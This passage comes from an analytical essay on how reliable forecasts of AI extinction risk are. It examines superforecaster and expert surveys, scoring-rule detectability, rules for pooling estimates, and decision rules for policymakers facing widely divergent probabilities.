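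However, a modest connection could exist without showing up in these data. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and it weakens every correlation with that score. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and extinction estimates is −0.2, so better forecasters give somewhat lower figures, and luck accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. The correlation one should expect to observe is then:

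−0.2 × √0.4 ≈ −0.13

With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would probably have missed this one. A true correlation of −0.5 would have appeared as about −0.32, which is hard to miss. The result therefore makes a strong connection unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

The 38 questions also barely separate the two camps. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Two people who make the same forecast get the same score, even if they disagree widely about extinction.

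A correlation also shows only whether more skilled people tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the best-supported estimate is 1%, and skill brings people closer to it. Pessimists would come down from 20% and optimists would come up from 0.01%, and the correlation could still be zero. A better test would be whether estimates are less spread out among the most accurate quarter of participants than among the least accurate quarter. The medians of the four groups don't show how spread out the estimates are within each group.

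Evidence from outside the tournament at least counts against the idea that worried people are bad forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a test of software repair (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for one of computer security (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

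This is a better record on AI than the XPT's, but the two aren't directly comparable. These people were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and some may have answered after a new OpenAI model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Within the survey, those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, with the later group ahead by a small, statistically insignificant margin. Once again, people with very different views of the long-term future had similar records.

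Nobody knows how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. *Is it so much to ask*, a review of attempts to combine forecasts of existential risk, cites researcher Luke Muehlhauser's finding that good data on long-range forecasters do not exist. It also cites an analysis in which longer-range predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were less accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track records to long horizons an open problem. It proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can calibrate forecasters on AGI directly.

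Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting earlier AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, but they argue that the milestones used to score forecasters often mean little. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it less important than it appeared, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

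More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%).

### Predicting other people's forecasts

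The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so scored highest on the long-range questions, gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Median for AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die) | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
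| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting opinions indicates skill at predicting events, these figures are evidence that the risk is lower than either group's median. Hadshar calls this plausible and notes some evidence that people who predict others' opinions well are also more accurate on short-range questions.

But the top fifth of the AI experts is only five people. The superforecasters' overall advantage also came entirely from predicting what other superforecasters would say, since both groups were about equally good at predicting what the experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their friends' opinions.

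People with typical views also have an advantage at this task, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the best predictors' own estimates would be close to the typical one, but the top superforecasters' median for extinction was less than a quarter of their own group's.

The 38 results cast more doubt on the idea. If people who predicted their colleagues' opinions well gave low estimates because they were better forecasters in general, then people with good short-range records should have given low estimates too, and they did not. The link between predicting colleagues' opinions and giving low estimates of risk does not seem to be any kind of accuracy that anyone has been able to measure so far. This argument is suggestive at best, because there were few questions.

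*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposed the method, calls predictions of other people's forecasts a "silver standard" and says researchers should trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict real events. The method was also meant for carefully chosen forecasters with excellent records, predicting the median forecast of another such team. The tournament's mixture of superforecasters and experts was a harder case for it.

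However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that several forecasters who stood out in public contests in two successive years, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and Peter Wildeford, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that sharing these forecasters' concern might have made the pattern easier to notice. Wildeford later came 14th of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI examined.

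### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records could never expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is therefore the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

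Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

The calculation assumes that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Most of the hundred million comes from that assumption, as the following steps show.

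Call G's floor ε, here 0.01, and suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G then differ only on the 1% of events whose probability p is below ε. If such an event doesn't happen, F scores better by about ε − p. If it does happen, F scores worse by ln(ε/p). F's expected advantage on the event is therefore about:

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the advantage is zero, this comes to ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event.

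When F and G forecast different events, luck can easily hide that tiny advantage. One of them may get many near-certain events, which are easy to score well on, while the other gets many with roughly even odds. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the typical random error in an average over N events is about √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than an advantage on the order of ε², N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

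When they forecast the same events, most of this luck disappears. They give the same probability on 99 events in 100, and so get the same score on those. Their scores can differ only on the remaining events, and nearly all the randomness in the difference comes from the rare occasions when one of those events happens. The variance of the difference is then about the average of p(ln(ε/p))² over all events, which is also ε²/4, so the standard deviation is about ε/2.

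After N shared events, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, and the standard deviation of that lead is (ε/2)√N. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

Nε²/4 = 1.645 × (ε/2)√N

N ≈ 11/ε²

Using shared events instead of different ones reduces the number required from the order of 1/ε⁴ to the order of 1/ε², or from a hundred million to ten thousand. With the constants included, the figures are about two billion different events and 110,000 shared ones. The Brier score requires about 8/ε² shared events, or 80,000, compared with more than a trillion different ones. These figures are approximate, because only about five of the very unlikely events would happen among 110,000.

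Forecasting tournaments usually put the same questions to everyone, so the lower figure is the relevant one. An organiser could reduce it further, to about 1,100 questions, by asking only about events that F puts below 1%, since the others contribute nothing. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

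Researchers can detect exaggerated tail risks in a field with hundreds of separate rare events, such as equipment failures or insurance claims, but extinction is a single event. A forecaster who is well calibrated on lightning deaths has shown that they can estimate small probabilities, but not that they know anything about advanced AI. Waiting wouldn't help much either. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who put the risk at 0.01% will have given survival a 99.99% chance, and someone who put it at 3% will have given it 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would be very weak evidence for the first person over the second.

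Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules push people toward high estimates, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They suggest that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should therefore report the higher end of it. But if a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, her probability of extinction is the average of the two, about 1%. This is close to the top of her range on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it follows from her beliefs.

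### Estimates over time

A reliable measure should change when the thing it measures changes, and ESPAI's risk estimate appears not to. Researchers who answered its question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet their forecasts of when such machines would arrive did change. The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of them by 2061, and the 2022 forecast was 2060. Grace and colleagues found that by the 2023 survey it had moved to 2047.

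The unchanging median of 5% is hard to interpret. Random answers would produce it too, since the median of a large sample barely moves if every round draws from the same distribution. Rounding can also hide a change, because so many researchers answer exactly 5% that opinion could shift somewhat without moving the median. A constant estimate may also be reasonable. The question already assumes that the machines will exist, so expecting them sooner doesn't automatically make the outcome worse, and growing attention to safety may have offset researchers' alarm at having less time to prepare.

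Asking the same people twice is more revealing, and LEAP has done this for a related question. In the summer of 2025, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which rates credit cards a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. They answered again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

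About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If the changes followed a normal distribution, they would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and random changes of that size would typically shift the average of 264 people by only 0.05 or 0.06 points. The actual rise was several times that, so it wasn't just noise, though much of the individual movement may well be.

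The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. The superforecasters had also underestimated AI more badly in the XPT, so they seem to have learned from a mistake. The two groups have nearly converged on the arrival of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in the same survey. Both gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the XPT, the AI experts had generally expected AI to reach new capabilities sooner than the others did.

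Even the revised forecasts may be too low. Panelists also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

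Events keep testing these estimates of AI's importance and speed, and the estimates show that forecasters on both sides will revise their views when results contradict them. Events don't correct extinction estimates in this way. Arguments can change them, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows for newcomers, but a persuasive talk by a sceptic might have moved the same audience the other way.

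### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave tested how estimates change with the assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute described one future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For each future, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert answered as follows.

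| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts also thought AI would account for a larger share of all catastrophic risk this century if progress is rapid, about two thirds instead of about 30%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt.

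"Pure noise" here means answers drawn from the same wide range regardless of the question. The next table shows which of the patterns described so far pure noise could explain.

| Pattern | Would pure noise produce it? |
|---|---|
| ESPAI's median stayed at 5% in new samples of researchers | Yes, if the samples were large |
| Accurate and inaccurate XPT forecasters gave similar extinction estimates | Yes |
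| XPT medians were higher for later dates, and lower for extinction than for catastrophe | No |
| LEAP's median for catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow | No |
| LEAP panelists raised their estimates of AI's importance on average | No |

So the numbers aren't pure noise, but some of these patterns require very little knowledge. Anyone can give extinction a higher probability by 2100 than by 2050, or guess that more powerful AI is more dangerous.

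Narayanan and Kapoor remark that the estimates mostly reflect how much people "fret about AI". This is a more serious rival explanation than pure noise, because worry could also produce orderly answers. The journal version of the 2023 ESPAI results has some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. Grace reports that 48% of researchers who thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. We would expect fewer such answers if they expressed only a mood. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and 5% is a natural figure to give an outcome that seems unlikely.

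People's answers can also be consistent relative to one another while their overall level is arbitrary. In a 2003 paper, the behavioural researchers Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described an experiment in which students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then said what they would pay for various goods. Students with high digits offered much more than students with low ones, yet nearly all offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. Their offers showed which item was better but were nearly useless as a guide to what either was worth. The college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT showed a similar pattern. Their estimates were far lower in the "1 in X" survey, but the ratio between AI risk and total risk stayed almost the same.

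If experts' estimates are like this, the differences between one person's answers are more trustworthy than the answers themselves. Suppose a panelist would have said 2% for slow AI progress and 10% for rapid progress, but her general pessimism multiplies all her odds by ten, so she says 17% and 53%. Her odds still rise by a factor of 5.4 between the two scenarios, as they would have without the pessimism. An outsider who doesn't know whether to believe 2% or 17% can still learn from her how much the pace of AI progress matters.

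That factor could also be wrong. All but one of the medians for catastrophe are round numbers, and a panelist who sees the two scenarios side by side may feel that the dramatic one deserves a much larger figure without a clear idea of how much larger. But the same panel made some conditional forecasts that can eventually be scored. For cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median expert forecast of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. By then it should be clear which scenario came closer, and the panel will have a track record on at least one harm from AI.

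## What can be decided from a wide range of estimates

A minister who has read these estimates still has to choose a policy. Even if she disregards the estimates because they vary so widely, her choice will suit some levels of risk better than others. She could instead pool the estimates into a single probability. This works well when forecasters roughly agree, but when they differ by orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on the pooling method.

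### Three ways to pool the same answers

The panel of five from earlier answered 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the result of pooling their answers by each of three common rules.

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 12.2% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log-odds and convert back to a probability | 0.64% |

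The geometric mean of the five odds is found by averaging their base-10 logarithms, which are about −5, −3, −2, −0.95 and 0. The average is −2.19, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 155.

The highest result is 19 times the lowest. Leaving out any one of the five experts changes the result by a factor of at most 5.5, whichever rule the minister uses. With a spread this wide, her choice of rule can change the result more than any single expert's opinion does.

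The median has the advantage that nobody can move it much by exaggerating. It is also the same person's answer in percentages or log-odds, so there is no need to choose a scale. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If the panel's two most worried members both moved to 90%, the median would still be 1%.

The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members are all estimating the same value, with random errors on the log-odds scale. It is also externally Bayesian, which means that when experts agree on how strongly new evidence counts, pooling their estimates before or after updating gives the same result. Suppose one expert estimates 1% and another 50%, and they agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. With the geometric mean of odds, the minister gets about 50% whether she pools before or after the update. With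 the arithmetic mean, she gets about 77% if she pools before it and 50% if she pools after.

Most of this apparent fault in the arithmetic mean comes from keeping the experts' weights equal. The worried expert thought the evidence was more likely to turn up, so its arrival is a reason to trust that expert more. If the minister increases that expert's weight accordingly, the arithmetic mean also gives 77% in both cases.

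The geometric mean has the better record on ordinary questions. In another 2014 paper, Satopää and five colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had an average Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. These differences are small, and the Metaculus data covered only probabilities between 1% and 99%. These results are little help in deciding how to pool answers of 0.001% and 50%.

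The arithmetic mean is the correct average for someone who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a listener who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the listener's probability should be the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

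The gap between the geometric mean of the odds and the average probability grows quickly as opinions diverge. Suppose one forager thinks there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 0.1% chance, which a hungry person might accept. Someone with no idea which forager knows more should instead average the two probabilities, which gives 25%, and not eat the mushroom.

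### Why disagreement can raise the expected risk

The same reasoning works for any number of experts. Let w₁ be the chance that the first expert's estimate is the right one to use, w₂ the chance that the second's is, and so on. If exactly one of the five is right, the laws of probability give:

P(extinction) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

When each weight is one fifth, this is the arithmetic mean. Averaging estimates has a surprising consequence for the argument from spread, since wider disagreement about a small risk usually raises the expected risk. In the next table, the median stays at 1% while three experts' estimates move further apart.

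| Answers | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 50% | 1% | 17% |

If the median estimate is 1%, an expert's estimate can be at most one percentage point below it but up to 99 points above it. This asymmetry is why ESPAI's mean was about three times its median. If the log-odds of the XPT AI experts' estimates followed a normal distribution with the spread that their quartiles imply, the mean estimate would be about 15%, five times the median.

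A minister who gives each expert an equal chance of being right should worry more when they disagree than if they had all agreed on the median estimate.

Critics object that averaging probabilities lets the most extreme answers decide the result. The person who said 50% supplies 10 of the panel's 12.2 percentage points, so the mean would still be 10% if the other four had all said zero. The person who said 0.001% could have said one in a trillion without visibly changing the mean, so if that person had excellent evidence of safety, the mean would barely reflect it.

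The objection is about the equal weights. Suppose the minister gives the 50% answer a 2% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the other four. Her estimate then falls to 3.7%. To get down to 0.64%, she would have to give the 50% answer less than a 1.3% chance and the 10% answer less than a 6.4% chance. She might have good reasons to distrust those two people that much, but neither their being in a minority nor the XPT's short-range results is reason enough.

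### "Means are misleading"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, argues against relying on averages at all. It starts with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to deploy powerful AI, safe systems must be harder to build than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones must gain enough power to overcome humanity. In a survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AI with human-level general abilities.

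The essay then uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study the apparent absence of alien civilizations. A computer picks one respondent's answer for each of the six steps, possibly a different respondent each time, and multiplies the six answers. It does this 5,000 times. Each result represents a world that the respondents' answers allow.

About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. Low answers have so much influence because a single step at 10% keeps the product at or below 10%. The essay therefore concludes that people probably live in a low-risk world, and it warns against relying on a middling average, which describes hardly any of the worlds they might be in.

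This describes the distribution well, but it isn't a reason to use 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Suppose nine out of ten parachutes fail once in a million jumps and the tenth fails half the time. Someone who takes one at random probably has an excellent parachute, but their chance of a failure is still about 5%, which is the plain average of the risks. The geometric mean of the odds is about four in a million, which is far too low to use in deciding whether to jump. In the essay's simulation, the plain average was just under 10%.

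The method also assumes that the answers to the six steps are independent, and it is, in the essay's words, "incredibly brittle" when they are not. Combining one respondent's answer to one step with another's answer to the next breaks up any consistent optimism or pessimism in a respondent's answers. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead gives a geometric mean of 2.3% and a plain average of about 17%. Neither calculation shows that the respondents' opinions cover the real possibilities, which the essay describes as the weakest part of its argument.

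The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%. It suggests making separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, rather than preparing for an average risk that may not exist, and spending much more on finding out which world is real. It might be worth giving up many of AI's economic benefits in a high-risk world, while in a low-risk world governments could treat AI more as they treat natural pandemics, with fairly light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong.

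### Keeping a range

Economists have long distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies this distinction to existential risk from AI. Philosophers and statisticians who take the distinction seriously sometimes represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. Someone might hold that the evidence supports anything from 0.25% to 12%, the range of the middle half of answers from AI experts in the XPT, without choosing a best figure within that range.

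An ordinary expected-value calculation can't use a range of probabilities, so decisions need other rules. Charles Manski's *Policy in an Uncertain World* discusses several for planners with only partial knowledge. They can first eliminate dominated policies, which never do better than some alternative and do worse in at least one case. They can then use maximin, which selects the policy whose worst result is least bad, or minimax regret, which minimizes how much worse a policy could turn out than the best one available.

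An invented example shows how these rules differ. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A government can do nothing, spend 1 unit on cheap measures that cut the risk by a quarter, or spend 50 units to halt AI development, which cuts the risk by 90%. The table gives each policy's cost plus the expected loss from a catastrophe, at both ends of the range of risk estimates.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.25% | If the risk is 12% | Largest regret |
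|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.5 | 120 | 58 |
| Cheap measures | 2.9 | 91 | 29 |
| Halt | 50.3 | 62 | 47.8 |

The halt is the best policy under maximin, because its figure of 62 is the lowest in the column for a 12% risk. The cheap measures are best under minimax regret, because they would cost at most 29 units more than the best policy, while the halt could cost 47.8 units more. A third measure that cost 5 units and did not reduce the risk would be dominated, so the government could reject it without deciding how likely extinction is.

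Extreme answers still influence both rules. Maximin depends only on the top of the range, and minimax regret would switch to the halt if the top rose from 12% to 15%. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates are reasonable enough to set the limits. If every non-zero answer from the XPT were included, the range would run from about one in 100 billion to 92%, and both rules would favour halting. Anyone who objects to the arithmetic mean because it gives pessimists too much influence should object more strongly to these rules.

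The example also shows when disagreement is harmless. Each policy has a break-even risk, above which it is better than doing nothing:

break-even risk = cost of the policy / (cost of a catastrophe × fraction of the risk removed)

The cheap measures beat doing nothing when the risk is above 1/(1,000 × 0.25), or 0.4%. The halt beats doing nothing above 5.6%, and beats the cheap measures above 7.5%. Experts who put the risk at 1% and 6% can both support the cheap measures without settling their disagreement, because those measures are the best option anywhere between 0.4% and 7.5%. Experts at 1% and 12% can't agree on the best policy, because the halt is better at 12%. For the pooled panel, the best policy depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 12.2% favours a halt, while the median and the geometric mean favour the cheap measures.

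The value of research into the risk can be estimated in the same way. If the government thinks 0.25% and 12% are equally likely, its best policy is the cheap measures, with an expected loss of 46.9 units. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would do nothing at 0.25% and halt development at 12%, for an average loss of 32.3 units. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about 15 units for the answer, fifteen times the cost of the cheap measures. This supports the advice in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to spend more on telling the two worlds apart, provided that research can do so in time.

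Some writers doubt that keeping a range adds anything. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure. They discuss the meetings in spring 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Someone who must decide whether to launch a raid can't act on a range.

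### Probability and confidence

Condensing a range into one number doesn't mean throwing away everything else about it. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish how likely something is from how sound a basis the analyst has for saying so. They divide the second question, which they call confidence, into three parts:

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how much the estimate depends on knowledge of the case instead of on the analyst's prior.
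- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how many different estimates the analyst considers plausible.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much further study might change the estimate.

The uncertainty in an estimate does not always reflect the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because a careful study shows that the race is even, or because the analyst has never looked at it. Climate scientists base their forecasts on detailed simulations, so their evidence is fairly reliable, but different models still give a wide range of results. Someone with a very strong prior may see only one plausible answer despite having almost no evidence for it.

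The spread of extinction estimates mainly reflects a wide range of reasonable opinion. In standard decision theory, neither that range nor the reliability of the evidence should matter once the decision-maker has settled on a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge this, but they think reliability matters to the ethics of political decisions. Many people believe a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete justification, just as a jury shouldn't convict someone only because guilt seems likely.

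A probability can be high but rest on too little evidence to justify using force, as with a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that the site was of course part of a weapons programme, but he could report this only with low confidence because analysts had not found the other parts of such a programme. Bush had said that the United States would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack.

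Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. In a survey experiment with national security professionals recruited through the National War College, each of the three parts separately affected how respondents judged a proposed decision. In another experiment, inexperienced forecasters recruited online could consistently tell the three apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasts do poorly on two of these three, the evidence and the range of opinion. They leave out responsiveness, which may be the most useful for deciding what to do now. If an estimate is likely to change soon, a government has a reason to delay expensive and irreversible decisions, as long as waiting isn't too dangerous.

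The adversarial collaboration found no question that would settle much of the disagreement by 2030. But LEAP's experts thought the danger would be much greater if AI progress is rapid, and by 2030 it should be fairly clear whether progress has been rapid. Until then, a government could prepare restrictions to adopt only if it is. This plan depends on having enough warning, though, and rapid progress would leave less time to act.

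### Reasons that citizens could accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better forecasts alone wouldn't be enough to justify restrictive policies. They appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others.

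Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify. A company that depends on open models could reasonably ask why it should make this sacrifice, and "the median expert said 3%" would be a poor answer if nobody could explain where the 3% came from. They would accept weaker justification for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

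They also distrust the expected-value calculation itself. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. If one also counts everyone who might live in the future, almost any probability seems to justify it. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

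This is a fair warning about the stakes, which can matter as much as the probability. The table above put the cost of a catastrophe at 1,000 units. If it were 100,000, the halt would be better than the cheap measures whenever the risk exceeded about 0.075%, and most of the disagreement among the XPT's AI experts would no longer affect the choice. The minister would then need to defend the cost figure at least as carefully as the risk estimate.

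Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

Their later work develops this position. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a research organization that will study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI.

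Kapoor and colleagues begin with four theses, none of which depends on a probability of extinction. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how quickly society changes. They favour a broad set of defences that includes more than making AI systems behave as intended, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that would work even if dangerous systems spread.

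They see some value in delay, writing that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they criticize people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, and people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. STABL also plans to test whether AI can automate AI research, partly to get early warnings of the effects. Such results could change a government's estimate of the danger even without agreement on today's probabilities.

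### Replies to the case against the numbers

One of the best replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is a comment on it by Aryeh Englander. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but argued that this uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, because nobody can be confident they are unnecessary without knowing the risk. He agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and suggested that they should also be helpful if it is high.

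The invented example supports him. The cheap measures lose the government very little if the risk is 0.25%, but they leave it 29 units worse off than a halt would if the risk is 12%. Requiring a policy to pass the test only at the low end implicitly settles the disagreement in favour of the optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk also needs support, because it is a forecast about the same unprecedented event.

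The legitimacy argument can also apply to people who build AI. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention drug approvals, where decision-makers must consider how far they can prove that their actions don't impose unnecessary risks. A citizen who has no say in an AI company's plans could ask it to justify even a small chance of killing her. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the freedom to develop AI and place the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. Starting from the freedom not to be put in danger would shift that burden to developers. The spread of estimates can't show which starting point is right, but it makes the choice more important because neither side can easily meet the burden.

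Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which an extinction estimate doesn't show. For asteroids, one can calculate the risk if no one acts and then how much deflecting them would reduce it. A similar baseline is hard to imagine for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of product development. Someone who estimates 3% may already be assuming years of safety research and new laws. If so, it would be a mistake to cancel those laws because 3% seems low.

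The example assumed, without evidence, that a halt would reduce the risk by 90%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the danger, a halt is worse than not halting at every level of risk, and the government should reject it whichever expert's estimate is correct. Surveys that asked experts for the risk with and without a particular policy would be more useful to a minister than another round of unconditional estimates.

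Grace's argument that policy rests on somebody's guesses anyway is a good reason not to ignore the experts. It doesn't fully answer the demand for reasons, since a government can make a guess it can't justify to the people it restricts. Ezra Karger partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain the important mechanisms behind a decision.

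Karger defends the estimates mainly as a way to make disagreement visible. In congressional hearings and workshops on AI, he says, people assume that the risk is big enough to matter but rarely state the beliefs they start from. Published probabilities give them something to compare their own views with, even if all the figures are wrong. He hopes to track the estimates over time, as economists have tracked professional forecasts of inflation since the 1960s.

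The adversarial collaboration is a good example of this use. Its numerical estimates showed that much of the disagreement was about timing. Without numbers, both sides might have said only that AI was dangerous, or argued about how worried to be. Even Narayanan and Kapoor use a number to explain what they mean by optimism. They say Lina Khan's estimate of 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would comfortably call techno-optimist, which puts their limit at around 0.015%.

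Some of the sceptics in that project thought the disagreement made little difference to policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one says that governments should respond the same way to a 1% or a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both are "too damn high". *'Dissolving' AI Risk* makes a similar point about spending. It argues that there are many cheap and neglected ways to reduce the danger, and that people can fund these before they need to settle whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

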